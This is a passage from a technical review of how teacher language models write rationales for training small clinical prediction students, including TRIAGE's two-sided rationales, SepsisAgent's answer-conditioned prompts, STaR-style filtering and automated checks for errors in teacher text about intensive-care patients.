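To build TRIAGE's training data, Jang and colleagues send the teacher two requests about each patient, one for each possible outcome. In one, the teacher must assume that the patient will die in hospital and list only findings that support this. In the other, it must do the same for survival. For P19, the outcomes are sepsis and no sepsis. The teacher may not mention the opposite outcome, describe normal values as abnormal or the reverse, or use data that isn't in the record. If nothing supports the assumed outcome, it leaves the answer blank.

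For the invented patient, the case for death would include the rising noradrenaline dose and failing urine output, and the case for survival would include the fall in lactate and the steady MAP. This shows the conflict between her readings more openly than SepsisAgent's template does, because the text includes evidence for both outcomes. Allowing the teacher to leave a blank also puts less pressure on it to invent a finding. SepsisAgent's prompt doesn't allow blanks, so the teacher has to comment on lactate even when nobody has measured it recently.

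Jang and colleagues tested this design on P12 by training the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on three kinds of text. A student trained to give only the answer reached an AUPRC of 0.534, and one trained on both rationales followed by the answer reached 0.564. A student trained only on the rationale for the true outcome reached just 0.431, even after the researchers averaged ten runs for each patient. That student has to commit to an outcome as soon as it starts writing about a new patient, and everything it writes afterwards supports that outcome.

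The advantage of two rationales over none is small, given that scores varied by about 0.02 across the five data splits. The damage from one-sided rationales is much larger. Two clinicians rated rationales for 30 patients on a five-point scale. They found the two-sided ones more helpful (4.55 against 3.93) but no more medically correct.

A much weaker version of the idea needs no training. Jang and colleagues added one sentence to an ordinary prompt, telling the model to weigh the evidence for survival and for death before deciding. With gpt-oss-120b on MIMIC-III, AUPRC rose from 0.288 to 0.303 and calibration error fell from 0.236 to 0.205, while AUROC dropped slightly. The instruction seems worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but the predicted risks were still badly calibrated.

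Neither TRIAGE nor SepsisAgent has the teacher argue against a treatment. Yu and Xueli (2024) came closer in *High Order Reasoning for Time Critical Recommendation in Evidence-based Medicine*, where they asked models "what-if", "why-not", "so-what" and "how-about" questions about treatment plans for eICU patients. When asked "why-not", the best model tended to choose a different treatment in 70% of cases where the patient had died after leaving intensive care. Nobody knows whether the alternatives would have worked, so the figure doesn't show good judgement. Still, "why not less fluid?" would be a useful extra question for SepsisAgent's teacher.

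### Dividing by organ system

Doctors often present an intensive-care patient organ by organ, and the SOFA score has the same structure. In their work on summaries, Ji and colleagues include a prompt that asks the model to rate the severity of each organ system from 1 to 10. They also compare free-form prompts with structured ones that have separate sections for vital signs, laboratory results, treatments, trends, important events and gaps in the data. Structured prompts made the resulting predictions less variable but no more accurate on average. Covering the same topics in each text still has some value for training data, because it makes the texts easier for a student model to learn from and for a program to check.

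The 76-year-old man from SepsisAgent's printed example shows why a place for each organ might help. At admission his oxygen saturation was 91% although he was breathing pure oxygen. His arterial oxygen pressure was 107 mmHg. Dividing that by the fraction of oxygen he was breathing (1.0) gives 107, while healthy lungs give more than 400. His lungs were apparently working very badly, unless the pure oxygen was only a brief setting on arrival.

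The state-analysis instruction covers blood pressure, heart rate, lactate and urine, but not breathing. The student's first analysis of the man covers the same signs and includes the phrase "no evidence of multi-organ failure", but leaves out oxygen. The student then prescribes the highest level of fluid, despite the risk to his lungs. This is one example, and the text comes from the fully trained student rather than the teacher, so the instruction may not be the cause. But requiring a line on the lungs would have made the omission less likely.

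An organ-by-organ prompt has its own weakness because treatments affect several organs at once. Fluid may help the invented patient's kidneys but harm her lungs, so two separate organ readings could recommend opposite treatments. A person would still have to weigh them, or the prompt would need a further instruction for doing so. The format would also show how little her table contains, since the teacher could not assess her lungs, liver, blood clotting or consciousness from it.

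### Dividing by specialist role

Several research groups divide the work among "agents", usually copies of a language model with different prompts. In *MedAgents*, an early example, the agents play medical specialists who assess a case separately, discuss it and agree on an answer. *D2MDT* (2026) assigns agents to hospital departments and reports better predictions on two health-record datasets. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) instead divides the work by task among five agents, which plan the monitoring, update the patient's course, propose alerts, answer questions and write a summary every 12 hours. Its test replays 317.5 patient-days of records hour by hour, and the system must decide at 7,742 points whether to raise an alert.

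Hou, Fang and Wang (2026) ran a more informative experiment in *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction*, because they changed one role at a time. Their "risk analyst" compares the patient with a similar past patient who died, and their "protective analyst" uses a similar patient who survived. Neither may make a prediction. An "integrator" reads both analyses, looks up medical information and estimates the probability of death. The main comparison used gpt-oss-120b as the large model and Qwen2.5-7B as the small one.

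A single large model ranked nearly 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.763. Using the same large model for all three roles lowered this to 0.730, and using the small model as integrator lowered it further to 0.706.

The assignment of models to roles did change how readily the system raised an alarm. With the large model in every role, the system flagged only 14.7% of the patients who died. With the small model as integrator, it flagged 61.1%, which Hou and colleagues regard as an advantage of the design. But the share of survivors wrongly flagged also rose, from 6% to about 32%. A developer can make the same kind of trade-off with a single model by lowering the risk score at which it raises an alarm, and the single model here ranked patients better.

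Hou and colleagues' results show that the model combining the readings can matter more than the readings. When they replaced only an analyst with the small model, in a smaller test on 100 patients, they saw no comparable jump in alarms. They didn't train a student on the analysts' texts, so the study doesn't show whether role-based rationales make good training data.

*AI Consilium* (2026), a set of tests for medical second opinions from language models, makes two criticisms of multi-agent systems. First, adding agents usually changes several things at once, including how much text the models generate, so a fair comparison has to give a single model the same amount of computation. Second, telling a model "you are a kidney specialist" may change what it writes about, but it adds no knowledge.

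### Why several readings are not several opinions

Agreement among three readings from a teacher is weaker evidence that they're right than agreement among three doctors who examine a patient separately. The readings come from the same model and the same record, and in SepsisAgent they also share the guideline rules and the doctor's action, so all three can easily make the same mistake.

Suppose three readers each judge whether a patient is getting worse, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and all three are wrong in 0.8% (0.2³), so when all three agree, they are wrong only 1.5% of the time.

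Now suppose that something in the record misleads all three readers in 15% of cases, and that their remaining errors are independent. If each reader is still wrong 20% of the time overall, each must err in 5.9% of the other cases. All three are then wrong in 15.0% of cases and right in 70.9%. When they agree, they are wrong 17.5% of the time, which is only slightly better than a single reader. The 15% is an assumption, but the example shows why agreement between a teacher's readings can't be used as a quality check until someone has measured how often they are wrong together.

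Errors can also pass from one reading to the next. In SepsisAgent's printed example, the 76-year-old man's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 0.9 at hour 4 and 1.6 at hour 48. (The values after admission come from the simulator.) Such a rise within two days meets the usual definition of acute kidney injury, yet the student cites the 1.6 and writes that there is no evidence of this injury. It then describes the patient as stable and continues the highest level of fluid, "especially in the early phase of sepsis management", a phrase it had also used at hour 0, when it was true. The assessment, forecast and decision agree with one another, but all depend on the misread creatinine.

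Later judgements can depend heavily on the first one even when a team has checked the training text. In *MVP-LLMs*, Hao, Tan and colleagues trained models on ventilator data from 165 patients. At each observation, the model estimates the distance to the best moment to adjust the ventilator, and at that moment it chooses the settings. GPT-4 wrote reasoning for the chosen actions, and medical professionals reviewed every passage. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.5 for its timing, which rose to 89.7 when the team gave it the correct distance at the first observation. Much of the gain isn't better judgement, because the model can simply count down from the correct distance. But a model that counts down from a wrong first estimate will carry the error through every later step.

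Clinical readings that disagree aren't necessarily independent. Jang and colleagues sampled ten analyses of one P12 patient from gpt-oss-120b, using the same prompt each time. One analysis predicts death based on a rising lactate, a falling platelet count and a low level of consciousness. Another predicts survival based on a lactate that stayed below 2, stable oxygen levels and normal kidneys. The average probability of death over the ten was 0.9, so most of them evidently predicted death. The two analyses differ only because the model picks its words with some randomness, and calling one a "risk analyst" and the other a "protective analyst" wouldn't make them more independent.

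Separate requests stop the teacher from copying an earlier answer, but they don't remove errors in the shared record. If four-hour averaging has hidden a fall in blood pressure, every reading will miss it. The monitoring system with five agents keeps their working texts separate but gives them a shared memory of the patient's course, so a false entry there could still mislead all five. Using different models makes the readings more independent. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes a separate specialist model for each type of data, such as heart traces and ultrasound images, with a score for how far each one disagrees with the others. Those models can catch each other's mistakes because they receive different data. Two language models given the same table would be less independent, because they were probably trained on much of the same text.

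For now, the better reason to ask for several readings is that they work as a checklist. The teacher has to cover blood pressure, trends and treatment every time, and a developer can score each part separately. Separate scores are useful because a teacher can do well on one part and badly on another, as GPT-5.4 did in the tests by Shen and colleagues.

### The missing experiment

Wu and colleagues do not report testing whether the three instructions help. Their ablation, which removes parts of the system to see what each contributes, compares the training stages. The first stage, which used all three instructions, raised the share of recommendations that followed the guidelines from 78.0% to 88.0% and cut unsafe ones from 2.75% to 1.09%. But that stage also taught the student the doctors' decisions and the guideline rules, and either could explain the improvement without the separate readings.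 TRIAGE's comparison is the closest substitute, although it varies the outcomes the teacher argues for, not the clinical angles.

A proper test would train the same student several times, with the same patients, rules and doctors' decisions, and change only the text between the record and the answer:

- the treatment decision alone
- one general analysis as long as the three answers combined
- the three answers with state analysis removed, and again with patient dynamics removed
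- three answers to reworded versions of a single instruction
- all three instructions in one request, and again in separate requests

Researchers should score each student's forecasts, treatment choices and factual errors. They could also directly measure how much the readings depend on each other by planting a mistake in the teacher's state analysis, such as a normal creatinine for a patient with failing kidneys, and counting how often the later answers repeat it. The reworded instructions are the most important test of the central assumption. If a student trained on them did as well as one trained on all three clinical angles, the benefit would come from more text about each patient, and a developer could drop the separate angles.

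## Whether to show the teacher the correct answer

SepsisAgent gives its teacher the doctor's treatment decision along with the patient's record, so the conclusion is fixed before the teacher writes any reasoning. The drawback is that the teacher justifies a conclusion it did not reach, producing what is known as an answer-conditioned rationale. A developer could instead supply only the record and let the teacher reach its own conclusion, but that conclusion is often wrong, and the teacher's text then contradicts what happened to the patient.

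### How the answer gets into the prompt

Wu and colleagues tell GPT-4.1 to make sure its reasoning "logically leads to the 'Target Action'", but also to "assume the physician's decision is not given" and never mention having seen it. They want this hidden because the student will later be given patients whose doctors haven't decided anything yet, so it would learn little from a sentence such as "the doctor chose a low fluid level, which seems reasonable". But the finished text looks just like an independent analysis, so a clinician who reviews it can't tell which reasons came from the measurements and which the teacher produced to fit the decision.

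SepsisAgent's second training stage uses the same method on about 1,000 longer examples, in which the teacher consults the simulator. A predefined plan supplies the treatments to try, the simulator predicts the patient's response to each, and the teacher explains its final choice, which is always the treatment the doctor gave. If the simulator predicts a better response to more fluid and the doctor gave less, the teacher has to find a reason to disregard the prediction.

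GLoC-EHR's teacher, the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, receives the true outcome and a text version of the record. Shin and Kim collected about 2,500 of its rationales, balanced across the three prediction tasks and between "yes" and "no" answers. They call them "label-conditioned, post-hoc rationales" and warn against reading them as evidence of what caused an outcome. Niu and colleagues also give their teacher the patient's diagnoses. The teacher first explains the diagnoses from the medical notes. It is then given that explanation and explains them again from the laboratory results.

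### Where the technique comes from

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used hints of this kind to fix a problem with models that learn from their own reasoning. They had a six-billion-parameter model attempt each training question, kept the reasoning only where the final answer was right, trained the original model on that reasoning, and repeated the cycle. Progress eventually stopped because questions the model never got right added nothing to its training.

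For each question the model got wrong, Zelikman and colleagues put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for the reasoning again, a step they called rationalisation. One question was where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. They removed the hint before training, so each example read "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

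The benefit of rationalisation depended on the task. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the model scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% after training on its own correct reasoning, and 72.5% after training that also included rationalisation. On school mathematics problems, the three scores were 5.8%, 10.1% and 10.7%. Hints turned failure into success on only 0.5% of the mathematics problems, so rationalisation had little chance to improve the score.

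STaR shows the model the correct answer only after the model has answered incorrectly. SepsisAgent and GLoC-EHR show the teacher the answer for every patient, including those it would have judged correctly without help.

### What the developer gains

The clearest advantage of showing the teacher the outcome is that its reasoning agrees with the label. Suppose a patient looks stable for 48 hours and dies on the sixth day. A teacher that hasn't seen the outcome will probably write reasoning that points to survival. If the training example ends in "death", the student learns that its conclusion needn't follow from its reasoning. Giving the teacher the outcome avoids this contradiction without dropping the patient from the training set. It also lets a hospital use a teacher that predicts poorly, such as an open model run on its own machines.

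For treatments, the doctor's decision may also reflect information that the record lacks. The doctor may have seen mottled skin or an ultrasound of the heart, neither of which is likely to be among SepsisAgent's 42 variables. A student trained on the decision benefits somewhat from what the doctor saw. But the teacher can't give the doctor's real reason, so its explanation may be wrong even when the decision is sound.

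A student trained on reasoning written with the correct answer in view can outperform its teacher. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, gave an eight-billion-parameter teacher 18,388 case reports with their true diagnoses and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on its reasoning. On 2,000 new cases, the better of their two students named the right disease 19.6% of the time, against 15.5% for the teacher without seeing the diagnosis. The reasoning may not explain this gain, because the study did not train a student on the diagnoses alone. The student's advantage was also largest for diseases with many training cases, and it had none for the rarest. A simple search for the training case with the most similar words did far better than either model, at 39%.

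### Why a known outcome can mislead the student

Zelikman and colleagues worked on questions that mostly have one right answer, which a good enough reasoner could find from the question alone. Two days of measurements do not determine whether a patient will die, so a teacher that is shown the outcome has information that isn't in the record and that the student will never have.

Imagine 100 patients with practically identical records, of whom 30 die. A teacher that knows the outcomes writes 30 texts arguing for death and 70 arguing for survival. Nothing in the records tells the student which text belongs to which patient, so the best it can do is argue for death 30% of the time. If x is the record and r the rationale, it learns the mixture

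p(r | x) = 0.3 × p(r | x, death) + 0.7 × p(r | x, survival)

Every training text that argued that the patient would die also ended in "death". So once the student has written such an argument about a new patient, it puts the probability of death close to 1, even though the patient's risk is still 30%. This is risk polarisation, which the student here learns directly from the training data. A doctor who runs the student once gets a confident argument that the patient will either die or survive, and which one is random.

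Treatment decisions have a further problem, because the "correct answer" is only what a doctor did. In the test records, doctors followed the sepsis guidelines 94.8% of the time by Wu and colleagues' measure. If the training records are similar, then in roughly one example in 20 the teacher has to apply the guideline rules and also arrive at a decision that breaks them. For instance, a patient's MAP might be 60 after plenty of fluid. The rules require starting or increasing a vasopressor, but the doctor did neither, perhaps because the patient had refused further treatment or the doctor was busy with someone else. GPT-4.1 has no information about this and may write that the pressure should recover with fluid alone, which the student then learns as a medical reason.

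Doctors' habitual mistakes are harder to notice than single ones. If doctors in a unit routinely give more fluid than patients need, thousands of training texts will explain why each patient needed it. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier systems for absorbing the habits of the doctors in the records. They added reinforcement learning partly so that the student would not be limited to the doctors' examples, but their first two training stages still teach it to defend those examples.

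### When the hidden answer shows

Telling the teacher not to mention the answer while it reasons may not work. Singh and colleagues told theirs not to use the diagnosis explicitly until the end of its reasoning. It still wrote sentences such as "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy", and the student learned to use the phrase. On the 2,000 new cases, which it saw without the diagnosis, the student wrote that "the ground truth" was some disease in 33.9% of its answers, and 89.1% of those named the wrong disease.

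The student's accuracy was 20.5% when it didn't use the phrase and 2.7% when it used the phrase with the wrong disease. The latter cases were also harder, which explains part of the difference. A second student, trained on the same texts with the phrase filtered out, reached only 10.6% on them. That is still about four times the first student's accuracy, so the false "ground truth" probably did lower it. Over all the cases, filtering raised accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%, although Singh and colleagues trained each student only once.

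As a side effect, the filtered student expressed uncertainty about half as often as the unfiltered one (2.1 times per answer instead of 4.5) and corrected itself less often (0.15 times per answer instead of 0.83). Singh and colleagues suspect that much of the lost hedging had come from the teacher disputing the diagnosis it had been given. The filtered student's confident statements were still a poor guide to whether it was right.

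Anyone who copies SepsisAgent's prompt should therefore search the output for phrases such as "target action", "the reference" and "the physician chose". This is easy, but it catches only explicit mentions of the answer. The teacher's choice of evidence still depends on the answer. For example, a teacher told that the patient died might leave out normal kidney function, and a phrase search would not detect the omission.

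Work on mathematical reasoning suggests that showing the teacher the answer also removes useful doubt from its reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) studies models that learn from a copy of themselves that has seen the correct solution. The copy expresses less uncertainty, and a student that imitates it can get worse at solving problems. In similar experiments, *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) reports that imitating the informed copy shortened the student's answers and made it explore fewer approaches, with no gain in accuracy. Pushing the student away from the informed copy helped briefly, but then the student's answers became long and stopped containing real reasoning. SepsisAgent's student learns from a different and much larger model, so the effect there could be weaker or stronger.

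### Arguing for both outcomes

TRIAGE's paired rationales are answer-conditioned too, since each request specifies which outcome the teacher should assume. But one of the two assumed outcomes is always false, and the requests don't indicate which. Every patient therefore gets one argument for death and one for survival, and the true outcome appears only in the last token of the training text.

For the 100 patients with identical records, this produces 100 texts that each contain both arguments. Thirty end in "death" and 70 in "survival". The arguments give no clue to the ending, so the best the student can do is learn the actual risk:

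p(death | x, both rationales) = p(death | x) = 0.3

Two details of the design preserve this property. Jang and colleagues train on both orders of the two rationales, so the student can't infer the answer from their order. They also allow no summary or verdict between the rationales and the answer. If the student first wrote a conclusion such as "overall, death seems more likely", its probability would again go to 0 or 1. The 30% is an ideal, however, because Jang and colleagues train the student on equal numbers of deaths and survivors, which would push its risk estimates up. They needed reinforcement learning afterwards to get well-calibrated risks.

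The three students trained on P12 show how much the choice matters. The figures are averages over five data splits, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Text the student learned to write | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.864 ± 0.015 | 0.534 ± 0.022 |
| Rationale for the true outcome, then answer | 0.838 ± 0.010 | 0.431 ± 0.036 |
| Rationales for both outcomes, then answer | 0.869 ± 0.010 | 0.564 ± 0.019 |

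Jang and colleagues made the one-sided texts from the two-sided ones by dropping the rationale for the outcome that hadn't happened. The teacher and the patients were therefore the same, but training on the one-sided texts, which gave away the outcome, worked worse than training without reasoning, while training on the two-sided texts worked slightly better.

Part of the one-sided student's poor score may come from averaging only ten runs per patient, since each run gave a probability close to 0 or 1. For a patient with a true risk of 30%, ten runs of 0 or 1 will average 0.1 or less about 15% of the time, and 0.5 or more another 15%. This noise makes the ranking of patients worse. In a separate test with gpt-oss-120b, Jang and colleagues found that averaging yes-or-no answers took about 30 runs to beat a single stated probability. More runs might have narrowed the gap on P12, but they would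 cost a hospital more.

A model that argues both sides may stretch the evidence for the less likely outcome. One P12 patient's consciousness score, which runs from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert), fell from 15 to 3 by the end of the record. When arguing for survival, the trained TRIAGE student wrote that the score had stayed at 8 or above. The instruction to leave a rationale blank when nothing supports it should make such errors less common, but it didn't prevent this one.

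### Keeping only the correct attempts

Another option is to leave the answer out of the prompt and discard every text that ends in the wrong prediction, which is STaR without the hints. The teacher wrote the remaining rationales without seeing the answer, but the patients they describe are no longer typical.

Suppose the teacher predicts outcomes for 100 patients, 14 of whom die, which is about the death rate in P12. It predicts death for 20 patients, and eight of them die. It predicts survival for the other 80, and 74 of them survive. These figures are invented, but a teacher could easily do worse.

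| Teacher's prediction | Patients who died | Patients who survived | Death rate among all 100 | Death rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 8 | 12 | 40% | 100% |
| Survival | 6 | 74 | 7.5% | 0% |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 14% | 9.8% |

The filter keeps 82 patients and drops 18. Six of those 18 looked likely to survive but died, and a warning would have been most useful for them. The other 12 looked likely to die but recovered. A developer can restore the overall death rate to 14% by repeating the eight remaining deaths in the training data, but the six dropped deaths will still be missing.

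The last column shows a less obvious harm. In the filtered data, every patient who looks likely to die does die, and all the others survive. Nothing in these data would teach a student to give a risk between 0 and 1. If the student copied the teacher's predictions, giving every risk as 0 or 1, its calibration error on the original 100 patients would be 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.075 = 0.18.

With a weaker teacher, the filter would remove most of the deaths. The version of Hou and colleagues' system that used a large model in every role flagged only 14.7% of the patients who died. At that rate, the filter would keep about two of the 14 deaths.

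Giving the teacher more attempts returns some hard patients to the training set. If it predicts death on one attempt in ten for each of the six missed patients, ten attempts will produce at least one "correct" text for about four of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%). But the developer then keeps the one text that predicts death and discards the other nine. Selecting texts by their answer has much the same effect as supplying the answer, but takes longer. Zelikman and colleagues tried more varied sampling in place of hints and got worse models, because it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. Most intensive-care predictions are also yes-or-no questions, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that such questions yield many poor rationales because a model can often be right by luck.

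STaR shows the teacher the correct answer only after a failed attempt, an approach that would keep all 100 patients. But the 18 texts written with the answer shown would be about exactly those patients whose records seemed to point to the wrong answer, so the teacher would have to justify the correct answer where it had the least evidence.

For treatment, a "correct" attempt is one that agrees with the doctor. Filtering would therefore remove attempts that avoided a doctor's mistake and keep those that repeated it. It would also be wasteful, because a random guess among SepsisAgent's 25 combinations matches the doctor's choice only 4% of the time.

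Jang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a simpler variant. The teacher could describe the evidence without seeing the outcome or giving a verdict, and the developer could then add the true outcome to every text and discard none. The description couldn't reveal the outcome, and the six patients who died unexpectedly would stay in the data. This variant needs only one request per patient. However, the teacher might still stress the evidence for whichever outcome it would have predicted, so having it argue for both outcomes is probably safer.

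### Marking uncertainty

A developer who wants a single rationale could give the teacher the answer and ask how strongly the record supports it, but asking for doubt helps only somewhat. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* tested a prompt that supplied the correct solution and asked for as much uncertainty as possible in the explanation. The texts became longer and regained some, but not all, of the lost expressions of doubt. Telling the teacher that a patient died also makes it harder for the teacher to judge how predictable the death was.

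The amount of doubt in the training text matters because the student will copy it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained three versions of one model to state their confidence, each on numbers from a different source. One source was the model's own stated confidence. Another was a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Each student largely learned the errors of its source. Where the original model was most overconfident, the student trained on the probe's numbers stayed within 0.16 of the probe, while the student trained on the model's own statements was off by 0.59.

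It would therefore be better to take the risk estimate from a source that has no access to the outcome. A specialised network such as GRU-D could supply it if trained only on other patients, since a network may partly memorise the outcomes of the patients it was trained on. The teacher would receive "estimated risk of death 30%" instead of "died", and would have to explain which findings raise the risk and which lower it. The student could still learn the true outcome from the final token.

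For treatment, the equivalent number is how often doctors choose each option for similar patients. Wu and colleagues' method of testing SepsisAgent on past records already requires this estimate. If doctors gave a low fluid level to 50% of similar patients and a medium level to 40%, the teacher could argue for each without being told which one this patient received. The teacher could manage two or three common options this way, but not 25. The final answer would still be the doctor's decision, mistakes included, but the teacher would no longer present a close decision as having only one reasonable answer.

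## Finding errors in the teacher's analyses before training

The teacher's text can misstate the patient's record, and the student will learn those mistakes. The three medical systems had little protection against this. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4.1 not to invent symptoms, but they report no filtering or review of the about 100,000 texts it wrote. They call the 1,000 longer examples in the second stage "higher-quality" but don't explain how they judged quality. Shin and Kim put their 2,500 rationales through "format and content checks" that they don't describe. Jang and colleagues relied on rules in the teacher's prompt and looked for invented facts only in the text the trained student wrote.

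A program can easily find some errors, but others need a clinician. The table gives examples of six kinds of error from the invented case of the 68-year-old woman whose noradrenaline dose tripled while her urine output fell.

| Error | Sentence about her at hour 24 | What is wrong | Cheapest way to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented value | "Lactate was 2.5 at hour 18." | nobody measured lactate between hours 16 and 20 | look up every number |
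| Misread trend | "Urine output is holding steady." | it fell from 160 to 60 mL per four hours | compute the trend |
| Wrong derived quantity | "She is passing 0.86 mL/kg per hour." | the true rate is 0.21, because the 60 mL took four hours | recalculate |
| Wrong definition | "Her MAP is 67, so she is not in septic shock." | noradrenaline is holding her MAP there | read the definition in the prompt |
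| Omitted finding | "MAP is at target," with no mention of noradrenaline | the dose has tripled since hour 8 | compare the text with a list of required findings |
| Unsupported cause | "The fluid brought her lactate down." | the record can't show what less fluid would have done | search for causal wording, then ask a clinician |

A small arithmetic error can reverse an analysis's conclusion. If the teacher doesn't divide the patient's four-hour urine output by four, the result is above the usual lower limit of 0.5 mL/kg per hour, and her failing kidneys look healthy.

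Errors in real texts are often less clear-cut. In SepsisAgent's printed example, the student describes the 76-year-old man's oxygenation at hour 4 as stable. His oxygen saturation was 91.2% at both readings, but he had gone from breathing pure oxygen to 43% oxygen, and the ratio of his arterial oxygen pressure to inspired oxygen had risen from 107 to 304, a very large improvement. At hour 48 the student calls him stable again and correctly gives his urine output as 185 mL in four hours, but doesn't mention that it was 701 mL at hour 4. A program that checked only single numbers would accept both passages.

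### A wrong definition of septic shock

Both the Sepsis-3 consensus and the prompt that Wu and colleagues gave their teacher require a lactate above 2 for septic shock, but their blood pressure criteria differ. The prompt requires a MAP below 65 while the patient is on a vasopressor. Under Sepsis-3, the patient must need a vasopressor to keep MAP at 65 or above despite adequate fluid.

The two rules give different results for a patient on noradrenaline with a MAP of 68 and a lactate of 3.0. They can also give different results for a patient who needs a vasopressor but hasn't received one yet.

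| Patient after adequate fluid | SepsisAgent's prompt | Sepsis-3 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 60 on noradrenaline, lactate 3.0 | septic shock | septic shock |
| MAP 68 on noradrenaline, lactate 3.0 | not septic shock | septic shock |
| MAP 60 without a vasopressor, lactate 3.0 | not septic shock | septic shock, if the patient needs a vasopressor |
| MAP 68 on noradrenaline, lactate 1.6 | not septic shock | not septic shock |

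The prompt's definition of shock also fits badly with its rule setting a MAP target of 65 for patients in septic shock on vasopressors. A patient who reaches the target no longer meets the definition, so the rule stops applying as soon as the treatment works.

This error affects the reasons the student learns. It doesn't directly teach the student wrong doses, because the final decision in each text is the doctor's. For the patient with a MAP of 68, the teacher has to write that there is no septic shock and then justify continuing noradrenaline. A doctor who later reads "not in septic shock" in the student's analysis may underestimate how ill a similar patient is.

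The prompts for all of the roughly 100,000 texts included this definition, but it gives the wrong answer only for some patients. Assuming that one text in 20 described such a patient, the student would be trained on the error 5,000 times in each pass through the data, and SepsisAgent's first stage makes two passes. The wording of the published prompt shows that its definition differs from the usual one, but counting the wrong statements would require the training texts, because GPT-4.1 may sometimes have used the usual definition anyway. The finished system's prompt repeats the rule, so the student also receives it whenever it assesses a patient.

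The source of the definition is unclear. Wu and colleagues list the rules they took from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, but none of them defines shock. They may have wanted conditions that a model could read directly from the current row of the table, since "needs a vasopressor" requires a judgement about what would happen without one.

Most automatic checks would miss this error because the MAP and lactate values are correct, and a second model given the same rules would probably agree with the teacher. A clinician could find it in a few minutes by reading the prompt, and should do so before the teacher writes anything. The developer could then have a program apply the Sepsis-3 definition to each patient and put the result in the prompt. They would first have to decide how much fluid counts as adequate and how old a lactate value may be.

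Rules also go out of date. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign issued guidelines in 2012, 2016 and 2021, so a developer working in late 2026 should check for a newer edition before copying SepsisAgent's rules. A developer who stores the guideline edition with each training text can find and rewrite the affected texts when a rule changes.

### Recomputing the numbers

A script can check most numerical statements once it knows which measurement each one refers to, but extracting that information from ordinary prose is hard. Jang and colleagues built a suitable format to test whether a student's predictions depend on its stated reasons. GPT-5.1 reads each sentence and lists the variables it relies on, specifying a range of values, a time window or the whole series. A script then finds the matching measurements and deletes them. A developer could instead use the same lists to check that the measurements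 exist.

It would be simpler to have the teacher write such a list alongside its analysis, giving the variable, time and value for every number it cites. The script checks the list against the record, then the analysis against the list. The developer removes the list before training.

A clinician should decide how much each variable can change before its trend no longer counts as "stable", because a change of 5 mmHg in MAP may mean little, while a rise of 0.5 mg/dL in creatinine can mean kidney injury.

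The script should also check the values the teacher receives. In SepsisAgent's second training stage, the teacher discusses the simulator's predictions, so a text can accurately quote an impossible number. In the printed example, the simulator predicts a level of −10.7 for the 76-year-old man's AST, a liver enzyme, although the level can't be below zero. The student's text mentions only "mild increases in liver enzymes".

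Another error appears only when related values are compared. For a medium level of fluid, the simulator predicts a blood pressure of 105 over 39 and a MAP of 80.7. MAP is roughly the lower pressure plus a third of the difference between the upper and lower pressures, which here gives 39 + 22 = 61. The predicted MAP is above the target of 65 and the calculated one is below it, and the student writes that every option keeps MAP above 65. Real records don't fit the formula exactly. The man's recorded MAP at admission was 70, but the formula gives 75. A check with a tolerance of 10 mmHg would accept the admission values and reject the prediction.

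### Matching claims to the record

Many claims, such as "history of heart failure" or "low sodium", contain no number. To check these, Shin and Kim wrote a matcher that compares each item in a rationale's evidence list with short descriptions of the events in the patient's record. They used it to reward and evaluate their student model, but it could also screen a teacher's text.

The matcher removes common words and gives more weight to rare ones. A word that appears in 10 of its 20,561 descriptions has a weight of about 8.5, and one that appears in 1,000 has a weight of about 4. The overlap between an item p and an event d is

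s(p, d) = 2 × weight of shared words / (weight of words in p + weight of words in d)

The matcher accepts the item if s is at least 0.55 and the event contains every rare word in the item. It also accepts the item if all the item's words appear in the event, or all the event's words appear in the item. In both cases, the item and the event must agree on words such as "high" and "low", on negations and on references to family history.

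The rule about rare words prevents some serious mistakes. Suppose the record contains "acute on chronic heart failure" and the rationale cites "acute on chronic renal failure". If "acute", "chronic" and "failure" have weights of 5, while "heart" and "renal" have weights of 6, then s = 30/42 = 0.71, well above the threshold. The matcher still rejects the claim because "renal" is a rare word that doesn't appear in the event.

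Shin and Kim also used logged output to test their rules. Treating "without" as a negation caused 30 rejections among 59,929 evidence phrases. All 30 were wrong because the word is often part of a diagnosis's official name, so Shin and Kim removed it from the list of negations.

The matcher still has two reported weaknesses. It rejects "kidney failure" when the record has "renal failure", although the two mean the same. It also accepts the bare word "sodium" as a match for a low sodium result, even though the word doesn't say that the sodium was low. The rules imply a third weakness. If the record contains just "pneumonia", the matcher accepts "pneumonia with a large pleural effusion" because the longer phrase includes every word of the recorded one, even though the effusion could be invented.

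The matcher's most serious limitation for intensive-care time series is that it ignores numbers. It keeps only words that begin with a letter, so it treats "lactate 9.8" and "lactate 2.1" as identical. A developer would need to combine it with the numerical script. The matcher also skips the reasoning after the evidence list, where a teacher could draw a false conclusion from true findings.

A higher threshold makes matching stricter but also rejects more paraphrases. When Shin and Kim raised it from 0.55 to 0.85, the number of different supported findings per response from their trained student fell from 4.2 to 2.7. Some of the lost findings were probably correct but worded differently. A high match rate also doesn't make a rationale useful. Untrained models could get a high rate by quoting the record, but their predictions were close to chance.

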